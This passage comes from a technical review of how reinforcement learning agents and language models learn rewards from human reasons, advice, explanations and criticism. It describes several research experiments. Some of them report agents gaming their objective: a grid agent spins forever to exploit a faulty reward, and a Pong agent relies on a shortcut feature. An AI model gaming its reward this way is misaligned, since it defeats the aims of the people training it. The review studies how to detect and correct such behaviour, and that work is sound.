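where ΔΦ_f is the difference between the two drives in feature f, and β measures how reliably the person answers. Suppose two drives differ by 2 in speed and by 2 in distance from other cars, and β is 1. If the weights are 0.5 for speed and 1 for distance, the person names distance with probability 0.73. If the weights are the other way round, the probability is 0.27. Hearing "distance" therefore makes the first set of weights 2.7 times as likely relative to the second. A comparison alone might fit both sets equally well.

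In simulations with seven features and 20 true rewards, the extra question led to significantly more accurate rewards for the same number of queries. Ten students then trained two rewards each, answering 20 questions of each type. In ten new scenes, they preferred the drive based on the feature questions 74% of the time. These participants had their own tastes in driving, which makes this better evidence about people than the mushroom study. However, the comparison matched the methods on the number of questions but not on the time a person spent answering them.

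People also compared drives more consistently when they had to give a reason. In a pilot study, the estimated reliability of their choices rose from 1.6 to 5.65. For two drives whose rewards differ by 0.5, that would raise the chance of choosing the better one from 69% to 94%. Basu and colleagues suggest that the pairs may have been easier to judge, rather than that people thought more clearly. When their program is going to ask for a reason, it tends to pick pairs that differ in only a few features.

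Letting simulated people skip the feature question when they were unsure helped slightly. For one true reward, the program's probability for the correct weights after 40 questions rose from 0.012 to 0.016. When the program tried to predict who would skip and chose its questions accordingly, the probability fell to 0.003. The researchers suspect that predicting skips interferes with how the program selects questions.

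### Teaching a feature the robot lacks

A person can only name a feature that the robot already represents. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets people teach the robot a new one. In the paper's example, a robot carries a cup over a laptop and the person pushes its arm away. If none of the robot's features can explain the push, the robot asks for feature traces. To give one, the person places the arm above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and guides it away until the distance feels safe.

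The feature should decrease from the start of a trace to its end, so each trace gives an ordering of states. The program applies the Bradley–Terry formula to every pair of states in the trace, so a trace of 39 states yields 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. Additional terms move the feature values at the start of all traces towards the same high value and those at the end towards the same low value. Once the network has learned the feature, the program adds it to the reward and uses the original push to set its weight.

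Bobu and colleagues tested this on a robot arm with seven joints, comparing it with a program that inferred the whole reward from demonstrations. The demonstrations contained more states on average than the traces (61 against 39), but the traces led to more accurate rewards at every amount of data. Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, giving ten traces for each. Their features were much closer to those of experts than to untrained ones, and rewards built from them were still more accurate than rewards learned from demonstrations that experts gave on the real robot. All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that a person can teach each feature separately before giving any demonstrations.

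A program can also find a missing feature without being given any reasons. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) added a small network to a driving reward with four hand-written features and trained the network on each person's comparisons. This improved predictions of later choices by 2% to 21% for 14 of 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best. But each driver had to answer 100 questions for training and validation, and a feature learned this way could itself be a confound. A feature trace takes more effort from the person but makes clear what the feature is supposed to be.

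### Marking the decisive moment

Sometimes a trainer can tell when a drive went wrong but not which of the car's many sensor readings shows it. Karalus therefore has the trainer mark the time steps that decided a preference. The program works out how strongly the predicted reward at each step depends on the state and action there. It does this by summing the absolute values of the input gradients, averaged over slightly noisy copies of the input. It converts this sum into a probability that the trainer marked the step and compares it with the actual marks. The full loss is

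L = L_preference + α₁ L_annotation + α₂ L_structural

where the last term keeps the gradients small, because people usually mark only a few steps.

Taken literally, the formula converts a gradient sum of 3 into a 0.95 probability that the trainer marked the step, and a sum of 0 into a probability of 0.5. Because the sum can't be negative, the program can never predict confidently that the trainer left a step unmarked. The loss also favours large gradients on marked steps, which Ross and colleagues deliberately avoided. Karalus limits this effect by softening the marks so that they are no longer strictly 0 or 1.

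Karalus tested the method on three simulated running and hopping robots, with 700 comparisons and ten runs for each. The average learning curve was higher with marks in all three tasks, but the difference was conclusive only for Hopper, a one-legged robot. The agents eventually reached the same reward with or without marks, so the benefit was faster learning. A program supplied all the preferences and marks. It chose which steps to mark by computing attributions for an already trained policy, and a person might choose different steps.

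*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) starts with a reward that a developer has got wrong. In one task, an agent must reach a goal on a grid. It gets 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step forward, but there is no penalty for turning. Walking three steps to the goal gives −2, while turning on the spot gives 0, so the agent spins forever.

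Their method, ITERS, works in rounds:

1. The agent trains for a while, and the program shows the trainer its best episodes under the current reward.
2. The trainer marks where unwanted behaviour starts and ends. The reason can be a feature, a series of actions or a rule, such as "more than five orders in a week".
3. The program makes similar segments by keeping whatever the reason refers to and randomising the rest.
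4. A network learns from these segments to predict how often the trainer has marked such behaviour. Its prediction becomes a penalty in the agent's reward, and the agent resumes training.

Gajcin and colleagues report that this corrected the faulty rewards in three tasks: the grid, a motorway where the reward left out lane changes, and a warehouse where it left out delivery costs. A program gave the feedback and named exactly the behaviour that the reward did not account for, such as four turns in a row. A person might notice that the agent is spinning but describe it less precisely.

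Showing the trainer the highest-scoring episodes is a useful safeguard whatever form the reasons take, because those episodes are the most likely to reveal any way the agent has found to exploit its reward. As in DAgger, the trainer responds to the learner's own behaviour.

### Marked errors in text

Developers also train language models on learned rewards. The reward model usually scores a complete answer, which gives little guidance when the answer is long. If the third of ten sentences is false, a low score for the whole answer doesn't show which sentence is wrong. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) adds that people find it hard to compare long answers reliably when each has a different mix of faults. It proposes that people instead mark where an error occurs and what kind it is. As Karalus describes the method, the developers chose the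 categories in advance, such as relevance and factual accuracy, and trained a set of reward models on the marked passages.

Marking a passage avoids one difficulty with swaps. Peng and colleagues point out that a program can easily swap the weights of two mushrooms, but can't easily swap the toxicity of two texts without changing anything else.

It also matters who writes the reasons. In the flight experiment, people wrote the descriptions and GPT-4 only sorted them into features, so the information about what mattered came from people. If a language model reads two answers and writes its own reason for preferring one, the reason reflects that model's judgement, including any confound it relies on. Training on such reasons may still improve a reward model, but that would not show that people's reasons help. As with classifiers, developers should compare training on real reasons with training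 on meaningless ones.

### Reasons from people in a 2026 robot experiment

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected human reasons and then trained a policy on the resulting reward. Annotators compared 350 pairs of paths that a simulated off-road robot had taken around obstacles. For each pair, they chose the better path and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path".

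The reward model has two outputs that share an inner layer. One gives the reward for each step, and the other predicts which reasons the annotator ticked. The loss is

L = L_pref + 0.2 L_reason + β L_reg

where L_reason is the cross-entropy for the ticked reasons. L_reg is a regularisation term that requires no reasons and discourages large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next. After training, the researchers froze the model and added its reward to the ordinary task reward with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Three annotators then compared the resulting paths without knowing which method had produced them.

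| Reward model's training | Success, weight 0.1 (%) | Preferred by annotators, weight 0.1 (%) | Success, weight 0.2 (%) | Preferred by annotators, weight 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7 | 33.1 | 65.0 | 23.1 |
| With reasons | 73.3 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| With regularisation | 75.0 | 68.3 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| With both | 78.3 | 67.2 | 73.3 | 80.0 |

Reasons clearly improved on comparisons alone, but regularisation did at least as well without needing any reasons. Adding reasons to the regularised model raised success by 3 points at one weight and lowered it by 8 at the other. The annotators' preferences hardly changed. Reasons kept the robot somewhat further from obstacles, with an average clearance of 2.18 instead of 2.05 at the higher weight, but that difference is small compared with the variation between runs at the lower weight.

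The result recalls Shrestha and colleagues' finding that random scores could replace human ones in visual question answering. Nayak and colleagues did not test random reasons, so the ticked reasons may have helped partly by making the model harder to overfit. Overfitting is plausible with only 350 comparisons.

### Can reasons remove confounds from a reward?

Nayak and colleagues' method gives little protection against a confound. The second output has to predict "safe clearance", so the shared layer must contain information about clearance. But the reward output can also use another feature that correlates with the preferred paths.

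Swaps act on the reward more directly. If every poisonous mushroom in the data were also heavy, comparisons alone could not show whether people were avoiding the poison or the weight. Swapping the weights would separate the two features by creating light poisonous mushrooms and heavy safe ones. But Peng and colleagues drew their mushrooms at random, so the features were not linked in this way. Their results show that reasons reduce the number of comparisons needed, but do not show how well swaps work against a confound.

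Bobu and colleagues encountered confounds that they had not deliberately introduced. Their inputs were the positions of the robot's joints and of the objects, and the orientation of the robot's hand. Accidental correlations in these inputs made it hard to train the network on all of them, so the researchers used only the positions or only the orientation. Although the traces focused on a single feature, they did not indicate which inputs the network should ignore.

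Traces could still help with an error like the one in the feeding task, because they can cover states that good demonstrations never visit. A trainer could start with the spoon at the mouth and move it away in several directions, including past the side of the head. These traces would show that the value decreases behind the mouth as well as in front of it, whereas marking the spoon's position as relevant would not. But the trainer would have to think of moving the spoon there before the robot had shown any sign of doing so.

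Tien and colleagues recommend broader data and further questions during training for this reason. To test feature reasons fairly, researchers would need to plant a confound in the comparisons, train one reward model with the true reasons and another with shuffled ones, and let an agent optimise each without a time limit. They would then score the agents by the true reward, since both models could exceed 99% accuracy on held-out comparisons.

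## Explanations given in words

The annotators who compared the off-road robot's paths chose their reasons from a fixed list. A trainer who speaks freely can give any reason, but usually leaves out details a program needs. "Stop at stop signs" names an object and an action, but omits the distance at which to start braking and the fact that a sign facing a side road is meant for other drivers. A learner driver fills these gaps from years of watching traffic, but an agent that starts from nothing can't, so its developer has to decide in which states the sentence applies.

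### Advice written as rules

In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) had an adviser watch a Q-learning agent and write instructions for it in a simple programming language, stating the conditions under which each applied. Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, shows a rule from an earlier version of this work, which tells the agent to move east and then north if an enemy is near and to the west and an obstacle is near and to the north. A program added each rule to the agent's network as extra units, which later training could refine or override. Without advice, the agents averaged a total reward of 1.32 after 3,000 episodes. Agents that received one of four sets of advice after the first 1,000 episodes averaged between 1.72 and 2.01. Maclin and Shavlik found that advice helped at any stage of training.

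Few trainers would write such rules, but many want to give advice. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people who could only give rewards to a simulated robot also used those rewards to guide its next action. When the researchers changed the robot to accept guidance, it learned significantly better on several measures.

### Advice tied to an object

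Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, designed an agent for ordinary sentences that don't specify a state, such as "jump on enemies". The agent plays a version of *Mario Bros.*, in which Mario runs to the right, collects coins and avoids enemies and chasms. The method has five steps:

1. Software for sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive, neutral or negative, sorts the trainer's sentences. Positive and neutral sentences count as advice, and negative ones as warnings.
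2. The program links the object in each sentence to the action.
3. The agent keeps a separate table of Q-values for each type of object. Each entry covers one position of the object relative to Mario.
4. When the agent first meets the object in a given position, it assigns the advice an artificial value larger than any reward in the game. It then follows the advice whenever it isn't exploring at random.
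5. After following the advice a set number of times in that position, for example 25, the agent removes the artificial value. From then on it relies on its ordinary Q-values, which it has been updating all along.

The agent therefore tries the advice everywhere and keeps it where it works. One participant advised jumping quickly to the right at a Goomba, a walking enemy. The agent learned that this works when the Goomba is to Mario's right, neither too close nor too far away. When the Goomba is directly above, Mario hits his head on it and gets hurt. The participant mentioned neither condition. Each update moved a Q-value a tenth of the way to its target, so 25 updates towards a steady target would cover 93% of the distance, which is enough to judge the advice fairly.

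A warning gets a large negative value instead, and the agent adds up the values for all the objects in view. In the example below, the trainer advises moving right for coins and jumping right for enemies, and warns against moving left near coins and walking right into enemies.

| Action | Coin, at first | Enemy, at first | Total | Coin, later | Enemy, later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
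| Jump right | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Move right | 2,000 | −2,000 | 0 | 10 | −50 | −40 |
| Move left | −2,000 | 0 | −2,000 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

At first the agent ranks moving right above moving left, because both warnings have the same weight. With experience it reverses the order, since running into an enemy reduces its reward far more than missing a coin does.

### What five players said, and what the agents learned

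Five people played the game and then explained it in their own words. Next, Krening and colleagues asked them to complete spoken sentences of the form "When Mario encounters an object, he should do this action". Finally, the participants filled in a survey that listed the objects and actions.

No participant gave a distance or a speed. Chasms killed Mario more often than anything else, but no participant gave advice about them in the free explanations. Three did in the prompted sentences, and all five did in the survey. The prompt raised the number of usable sentences from 19 to 27 but made the advice worse, because almost all of it was to jump, and jumping straight up eventually loses the level. The researchers blame the effort of recalling the game while fitting a sentence pattern.

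The sentiment software, trained on film reviews, correctly classified 56% of the free sentences and 50% of the prompted ones. Most errors were advice misclassified as warnings. For example, it classified "If you see a shell shooting at you, jump to avoid it" as negative because the sentence mentions a danger. The researchers then split each sentence classified as negative into clauses and counted the sentence as advice if at least half of the clauses were positive or neutral. This raised accuracy to 83% for the free sentences and 86% for the prompted ones.

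The reasons people gave contributed to these errors, because a reason for an action often names the harm it prevents. From "Jump on an enemy so you do not lose a life", the program could use only the instruction to jump on an enemy, and it discarded the reason. Krening and colleagues suggest that future work could turn such reasons into information about rewards.

The researchers trained the agents on survey answers, where participants had already matched objects to actions. The results therefore test the object-focused method but not its ability to understand speech. After 400 trials, Mario fell into 16% of chasms with the best participant's advice and 34% with no advice. The researchers labelled advice as good or bad by how well the resulting agents performed, so the gap between the best of five participants and no advice overstates what a typical trainer would achieve. For coins, adding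 warnings to one participant's advice roughly doubled the reward.

Even with good advice, the agent fell many times, partly because its description of the state did not include Mario's speed. The agent could not distinguish a slow approach to a chasm from a fast one, and the same jump might succeed in one case and fail in the other.

In a later paper, *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh object that many researchers test such methods with simulated feedback and measure only how quickly the agent learns. A method can do well on that test and still frustrate the people who use it.

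*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, by Sumers, Ho and colleagues, uses the sentiment of a trainer's comments to infer what the trainer wants instead of which action to take. Their program breaks a comment into positive or negative sentiment about particular features, then fits a reward function to those sentiments. If a trainer called a drive "nice and smooth, but too close to the cyclist", the program would raise the estimated reward for smoothness and lower it for closeness to cyclists. An agent with these rewards can plan how to pass a cyclist on a road the trainer never saw, so the trainer does not have to specify when the comment applies. However, the developer must first have included smoothness and closeness to cyclists among the features.

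### Learning to predict an explanation

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) train the agent to predict explanations instead of translating them into actions or rewards. In their main task, the agent enters a room with four objects and must pick the one that is unique in some way, for example the only green one. Every other property comes in pairs, so the agent has to compare all four objects.

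A program writes two sorts of sentence during training. One describes the relevant properties of the object the agent is facing. The other comes after the agent has chosen, and explains which properties made the choice right or wrong. The agent's network has a visual part and a memory, which feed separate outputs for its actions and its value estimates. Lampinen and colleagues add an output that generates the sentence word by word, with the loss

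L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, m)

where wₜ is the t-th word of the explanation and m is the content of the agent's memory. Training lowers this loss together with the usual reinforcement learning losses. The agent never receives the sentences as input, so it can work without them after training.

| Task | Rewards only | Rewards and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Find the unique object in a flat room | Partial learning, mostly by position and colour | Over 90% correct |
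| Find it in a three-dimensional room | Close to chance | Over 90% correct |
| Choose after training in which colour, shape and texture all indicated the same object | Prefers colour | Over 85% of choices follow the explained feature |
| Find out by experiment which feature earns the reward | Not learned | High success |

The third task tests for confounds. In training, one object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards could not show which property mattered. Agents whose explanations mentioned only shape later chose the object with the unique shape when a different object was unique in each property. This partly answers the doubt about whether the off-road robot's reward model used the reasons it learned to predict, because here the extra output did change which property the policy used. But all three properties predicted the reward equally well in training, so the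 experiment doesn't show what happens when a confound earns more reward than the explained feature.

In the fourth task, the agent had a wand that could change an object's colour, shape or texture. The hidden rule, for example that only unique shapes earn a reward, stayed the same for four rounds. Correct choices earned 1 point in each of the first three rounds and 10 in the last, when the wand no longer worked. The explanations named the relevant property, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape". The agent had to predict these explanations, so it had to work out the rule from what happened when it used the wand. If it could have read them, it would not have needed to experiment.

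An agent can obey "jump right" without understanding why, but to predict "incorrect, the other objects are squares", it must represent shapes in its memory. Its policy is then free to use that information if it helps to earn reward. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this freedom could make the method less harmful than stricter constraints in domains too complex for simple explanations. Predicting explanations may also steady training, because the correct explanation for a given situation and choice is fixed. The agents did learn to predict the explanations much faster than they learned the tasks.

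Lampinen and colleagues also tested meaningless explanations, a control that many experiments lack. Sentences drawn at random from other rooms gave no benefit. Sentences that fitted the room but didn't depend on what the agent had done helped much less than the real explanations. Training the agent to reconstruct the whole picture, a target with far more information, didn't solve the tasks either. Supplying the explanations as input rather than as a target did not help, perhaps because an agent can more easily ignore an input.

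This is strong evidence that the content of the explanations mattered, though the researchers trained only two to five agents per condition. It is weaker evidence that people could teach agents this way. A program wrote accurate explanations throughout training, and the agents needed many repetitions because they were learning the language and the task at once. Lampinen and colleagues also note that *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* found no improvement from using explanations as targets in language tasks.

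### Criticism of a language model's answers

A large language model writes an answer as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its policy gives a probability for each possible next token. The model can already process the language its trainers use, so a developer can put a trainer's criticism straight into the model's input and ask for a better answer.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes how to turn such exchanges into training data. Each example consists of a question x, a criticism v of the model's first answer, and a revised answer a*. Suppose the question is whether a driver may run a stop sign on an empty road, and the model answers yes. The criticism is that the law requires a full stop, and the revised answer is no. Early methods discarded the criticism and trained the model to produce a* from x alone, treating a* as a fixed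 label. Later methods kept v in the input so that the model learned how criticism leads to a correction, but a model trained this way may get better at revising without getting better at answering the first time.

*Text2Grad* (2025) uses criticism to train particular tokens. It converts a written critique into rewards for spans, or stretches of the answer, and then updates the policy token by token. The baseline is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a single score for each answer. In its simplest form, an update for an answer with tokens w₁, w₂ and so on is

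Δθ = α Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where Aₜ is the credit given to token t. COACH uses the same rule for single actions. Suppose the model writes "Stop at the sign. The speed limit after it is 80", and the critic replies that the first sentence is right but the limit is 50. The numbers here are invented.

| Part of the answer | Credit from a single score | Credit from the criticism |
|---|---|---|
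| "Stop at the sign." | −0.2 | 1 |
| "The speed limit after it is" | −0.2 | 0 |
| "80" | −0.2 | −1 |

If an answer with a correct first sentence gets a single low score, the update makes that sentence less likely too. Training can eventually correct this, but only after the model produces other answers that begin with the same sentence and score well. PPO makes learning steadier by estimating the expected score and limiting the size of each update, but it does not identify which words were wrong.

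*Text2Grad* reports consistently better answers and better sample efficiency than PPO with single scores in summarising, writing code and answering questions. The gains also appeared with a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. But PPO with single scores uses neither written criticism nor separate rewards for each part of an answer, so this comparison can't show which of the two caused the gains. A third group trained on span rewards from a source other than written criticism would help to separate their effects.

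Some criticism also can't be tied to a specific span of the answer. If the critic objects that the answer doesn't mention pedestrians, there is no span to mark. The criticism "too confident" may apply a little to every sentence. A method that attaches criticism to spans has to drop such remarks or assign them to arbitrary ones, whereas a model that revises its answer can add a sentence about pedestrians.

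*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) keeps the criticism as text for longer. It trains a model to act over several steps, and alternates between two kinds of training:

1. The critic writes a critique of an action. Its training uses a "language Bellman backup", a version of the Q-learning update that works with text instead of numbers.
2. A refinement policy produces improved actions, and the ordinary policy learns to imitate them.

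The policy and the critic are the same language model with different prompts, so no person writes the critiques. The paper presents this textual signal as richer and more stable than the numbers used in ordinary policy gradient training. But the Bellman backup gives the critic bootstrapped targets instead of the fixed labels that a person's comments would provide, so an error in the critique of a later step could spread to the critiques of earlier steps.

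### How much a sentence adds to a score

A sentence need not contain more information than a score. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of critique for mathematical problems, two written by simple rules and one by a model:

- "The generated solution is incorrect."
- The same sentence followed by the right answer, for example 7/25.
- A model's step-by-step assessment of the solution, which ends in a verdict.

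The first is equivalent to a score of zero. The second adds the answer, but the learner still has to find the mistake in its reasoning. Only the third could point to the faulty step, but it could also point to the wrong one, because the model has to judge which step is faulty, while the rules work from a known answer. If an experiment gives the learner the right answer along with the criticism, any improvement over learning from scores may come from the answer rather than the criticism.

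In the wand task, the lack of reward after a failed choice rules out few possibilities, because the agent might have picked the wrong property or merely the wrong object. Telling the agent "the dimension is shape" reduces three possible rules to one, provided it knows what "shape" refers to. Free-form sentences such as "be careful at junctions" are harder to interpret, and even another person might not know which states and actions the speaker had in mind.

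### When the criticism is wrong

Krening and colleagues tested deliberately harmful advice written by one of the researchers. The agent recovered quickly and then did as well at chasms as an agent with no advice. Mediocre advice was sometimes harder to overcome. For example, suppose that standing still near a coin is worth −5, jumping straight up is worth 3 and jumping right is worth 10, and that untried actions start at zero. If the agent tries the harmful advice to stand still, it will then prefer any untried action. But if it tries the mediocre advice to jump straight up, it will keep doing so because 3 is better than zero, and will discover the better jump only through random exploration. Late in training, the agent explored on just 15% of its steps.

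This kind of recovery also requires that mistakes do little harm. If the program misreads the warning "do not walk right into an enemy" as advice to walk into enemies, Mario does so until he has tried it the set number of times in every position. That is acceptable in a game, but not when a car could hit a pedestrian.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that a language model trained with criticism in its input may learn to follow criticism even when it is wrong. If every criticism in the training data is right, the model gets no practice at rejecting wrong ones.

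*Critique-RL* (2025) shows how this affects critics themselves. A critic model comments on another model's answer, and that model tries again. The critic's first training examples came from a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the researchers filtered them by whether the revised answer was correct. The critic's reward depends on the two attempts. With such indirect rewards, some critics became too conservative and encouraged the other model to keep its answers. Others became too aggressive, so the model corrected more wrong answers but was also more likely to change right answers to wrong ones.

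Whether an aggressive critic helps depends on how good the first answers are. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the criticism repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after revision is

a + (1 − a)f − ah.

Suppose a critic corrects half of a model's wrong answers and spoils one in eight of its right ones. It would raise accuracy from 50% to about 69%, leave 80% unchanged, and lower 90% to about 84%. A critic that helps early in training can therefore do harm later, even if its error rates stay the same. In mathematics, a developer can detect this by checking the answers. For a summary, the only check may be another opinion, and a policy trained only on the criticism has no separate reward, such as one based on Mario's coins and injuries, to correct it.

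## Showing people the agent's reasons and using their corrections

A trainer who sees only an agent's behaviour has to guess what the agent relies on before giving a useful reason. A program that displays its reasons removes some of this guesswork, and the exchange becomes a loop:

1. The program makes a decision and displays the features that affected it most.
2. A person checks the display and marks what is wrong.
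3. The developer changes or retrains the model to fit the correction.
4. The program displays its new reasons or its new behaviour, and the person decides whether the change helped.

### Correcting an email sorter

EluciDebug, which Kulesza and colleagues built to sort email, is an early and unusually simple case. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. The classifier starts with the odds that an email is about work and, for each word, multiplies them by the ratio of the word's frequency in work emails to its frequency in personal ones.

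Suppose a colleague called Dave writes about baseball, and the odds of "work" to "personal" start out even. With invented ratios of 6 for "Dave" and 0.5 for "baseball", the odds become 6 × 0.5 = 3, so the program gives "work" a probability of 0.75. Relabeling the email as personal doesn't identify which word caused the error. In EluciDebug, the user can see how much each word contributed and change the ratio for "baseball" to 0.1. The odds then fall to 0.6 and the probability of "work" to 0.375. The change also applies to every later email that mentions baseball.

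The display shows the weights this classifier uses, so it can't misrepresent the classifier, and the user's change takes effect exactly as made. Teso and colleagues report that EluciDebug helped people understand the system and adapt it to their needs more quickly. The principles they list for it include that explanations should be accurate and complete without overwhelming the user, and that a program should always act on corrections and make them easy to reverse. These aims conflict, since a complete account of a large model would overwhelm anyone, and Teso and colleagues know of no general method that achieves them all.

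A deep network has no single weight for "baseball" or for the dashboard light. Its saliency map comes from a separate calculation, and users can correct the network only indirectly, through altered examples, as in CAIPI, or through an explanation penalty. Both the explanation and the correction can therefore fail in ways they couldn't in EluciDebug.

### Correcting one step in a sequence

A classifier judges each email separately, but an agent's mistake may begin long before it becomes visible. Suppose a car accelerates out of a bend, detects a stop sign, brakes and stops past the line. A saliency map for the braking decision highlights the sign, which is the right reason to brake. The mistake was accelerating a few seconds earlier, so the trainer has nothing to correct in the braking map.

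*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts over 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy. Corrections need the same distinction, because "ignore the light" could apply to this frame, this approach to the junction or all driving. If the trainer means only this frame, the agent may still use the light elsewhere, but a developer who applies the correction everywhere may cause the agent to ignore a warning light that it should obey.

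The trainer also has to make clear whether the feature is irrelevant to the choice of action or to the reward that follows, because it may affect only the reward, as the lamp in the corridor does. It helps to name a better reason, because an agent that may no longer use the dashboard light could start to rely on the click of the brake pedal instead.

Correcting an agent also takes longer because, as with DAgger, each round brings new states to review. A trainer who reviews 20 decisions in each of 15 rounds, at ten seconds per decision, would spend 50 minutes reviewing, plus the time needed to find the decisions worth reviewing.

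### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

A developer can test a displayed reason by changing the feature it points to and watching what the agent does. If a saliency map highlights the dashboard light, the developer can switch the light off in the simulator and see whether the car still brakes. The rest of the scene has to stay the same, or the agent might be responding to some other change. It also helps to compare both the next action and the final score, because a feature can change one action without affecting the result, or have a small effect at each step that adds up.

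*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a case where such a test mattered. Its agents, called SCoBots, first turn the screen into a list of readable concepts, such as the positions of objects, and then choose actions using only that list, a restriction called a bottleneck. The researchers expressed the agent's decisions as a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the concepts. SCoBots performed competitively on every game tested, so making the agents readable did not make them play poorly.

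In Pong, a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree showed that the agent relied on the vertical position of the opponent's paddle, although one would expect a good agent to follow the ball. The opponent also has to follow the ball, so its paddle is usually at about the ball's height. The ball flickers on the screen, and the researchers suggest that the agent used the paddle because it was more reliable.

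In ordinary games, the two strategies look almost the same. If the ball is at height 60 and the opponent's paddle is at 58, an agent following either one moves to nearly the same place. To separate the strategies, the researchers used a version of Pong that hides the opponent. The scores of both the SCoBots and ordinary deep agents collapsed. The ordinary agents apparently had the same weakness, but no readable list that could have revealed it before the test.

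The researchers then looked for a remedy in the bottlenecks, where a person can delete the opponent's paddle from the list of concepts and retrain the part that chooses actions. One deletion covers every state, whereas a trainer using EXPAND would have to leave the paddle out of the boxes in frame after frame. In the EXPAND experiments, the simulated trainer boxed both paddles in Pong as relevant, so its boxes would not have discouraged this shortcut.

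The simulated trainer was partly right, because a skilled player looks at the opponent to decide where to aim. Deleting the opponent's paddle removes a confound for finding the ball, but also information useful for placing a shot. A more precise correction would let the agent use the paddle for aiming but not for locating the ball, which a list of permitted concepts can't express.

Concept-based agents also need a developer to choose the concepts, and a program to detect them. This is easy in Pong, which has two paddles and a ball, but much harder on a real road. If the developer leaves out police officers, the agent can't respond to one at a junction, and its explanations won't show that the concept is missing.

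### Whether people can read the reasons

Even an accurate display does not help if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) used Ms. Pacman to test whether people draw the right one. In this game, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The researchers trained four agents by deep Q-learning, each with a different reward: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, for surviving, or for losing lives quickly. One hundred people then saw explanations of the agents' decisions and tried to identify each agent's goal.

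Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The last two columns cover only the answers that participants marked "confident" or "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct (%) | Confident answers, out of 400 | Correct when confident (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0 | 271 | 57 |
| Forecast of the rewards in the next 40 steps | 34.9 | 180 | 37 |
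| Description of the next action in words | 28.7 | 220 | 28 |
| Saliency map | 22.5 | 188 | 24 |

With saliency maps, people identified the agent's goal no better than chance, yet they were confident in nearly half of their answers. The most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For the agent that was trying to lose lives, participants most often said that the agent was eating dots. A person who misunderstood a driving agent this badly could not give it a useful correction.

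The reward forecasts did better mainly because one goal was easy to recognise. Only the agent trying to lose lives expected negative rewards, and people identified it 50.5% of the time. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30%.

The saliency maps may still have shown accurately what affected the agent's next action. Such a map can reveal little about the agent's goal, since an agent trying to eat a ghost and one trying to escape it both have to attend to the ghost. The test also favoured explanations that extend further into the future, and some participants reported that the explanations or the task had confused them. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well people thought they understood an explanation and how accurately they used it, so a developer can't find out whether a display works by asking people whether they understand it.

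### Reviewing a learned reward

A person can also inspect the reward before any agent learns from it. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) presents a method for this, REVEALE. In the paper's example, a car has learned from recordings in which drivers stopped for people walking dogs. No recording shows a dog on its own. A reward for stopping only when a person and a dog appear together fits the recordings just as well as a reward for stopping for either one.

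The program first works out, from pairs of ranked recordings, how probable each possible reward function is. It then works with a tester as follows:

1. The program takes the most probable reward function and shows its value in a state from the recordings, with an attribution for each feature.
2. The tester approves or rejects the explanation.
3. After a rejection, the program shows an explanation from another possible reward function, and the tester chooses the better of the two.
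4. The program recalculates the probabilities, favouring reward functions whose explanations resemble the chosen one, and starts again.

In *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), Mahmud and colleagues give possible attributions for a person with dogs: 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for other objects. A tester can infer from the low figure for dogs that the car may not stop for a dog alone, even though no recording shows that situation. The method's main attraction is that the tester doesn't have to list every situation missing from the recordings, though the tester does have to recognise that 0.15 is too low.

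For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the list of weights, and it is the same in every state. A person who could write one exactly correct explanation would therefore have written out the whole reward, leaving the program nothing to learn. It is more realistic to ask the person to choose between two explanations. Under idealised assumptions, each choice rules out half of the remaining reward functions on average, so ten choices leave about 0.1% of the original set.

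The version for weighted sums, however, needs the tester to be right every time. It gives zero probability to any reward function that conflicts with a choice, so a single mistake can permanently eliminate the true one. A tester who is right 98% of the time has a 27% chance of making all 64 choices in the experiments correctly. The version for neural networks uses a softer penalty, which should make mistakes less damaging.

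The next table shows the average reward agents earned in new situations after learning from each reward function. A program chose between the explanations and always chose correctly.

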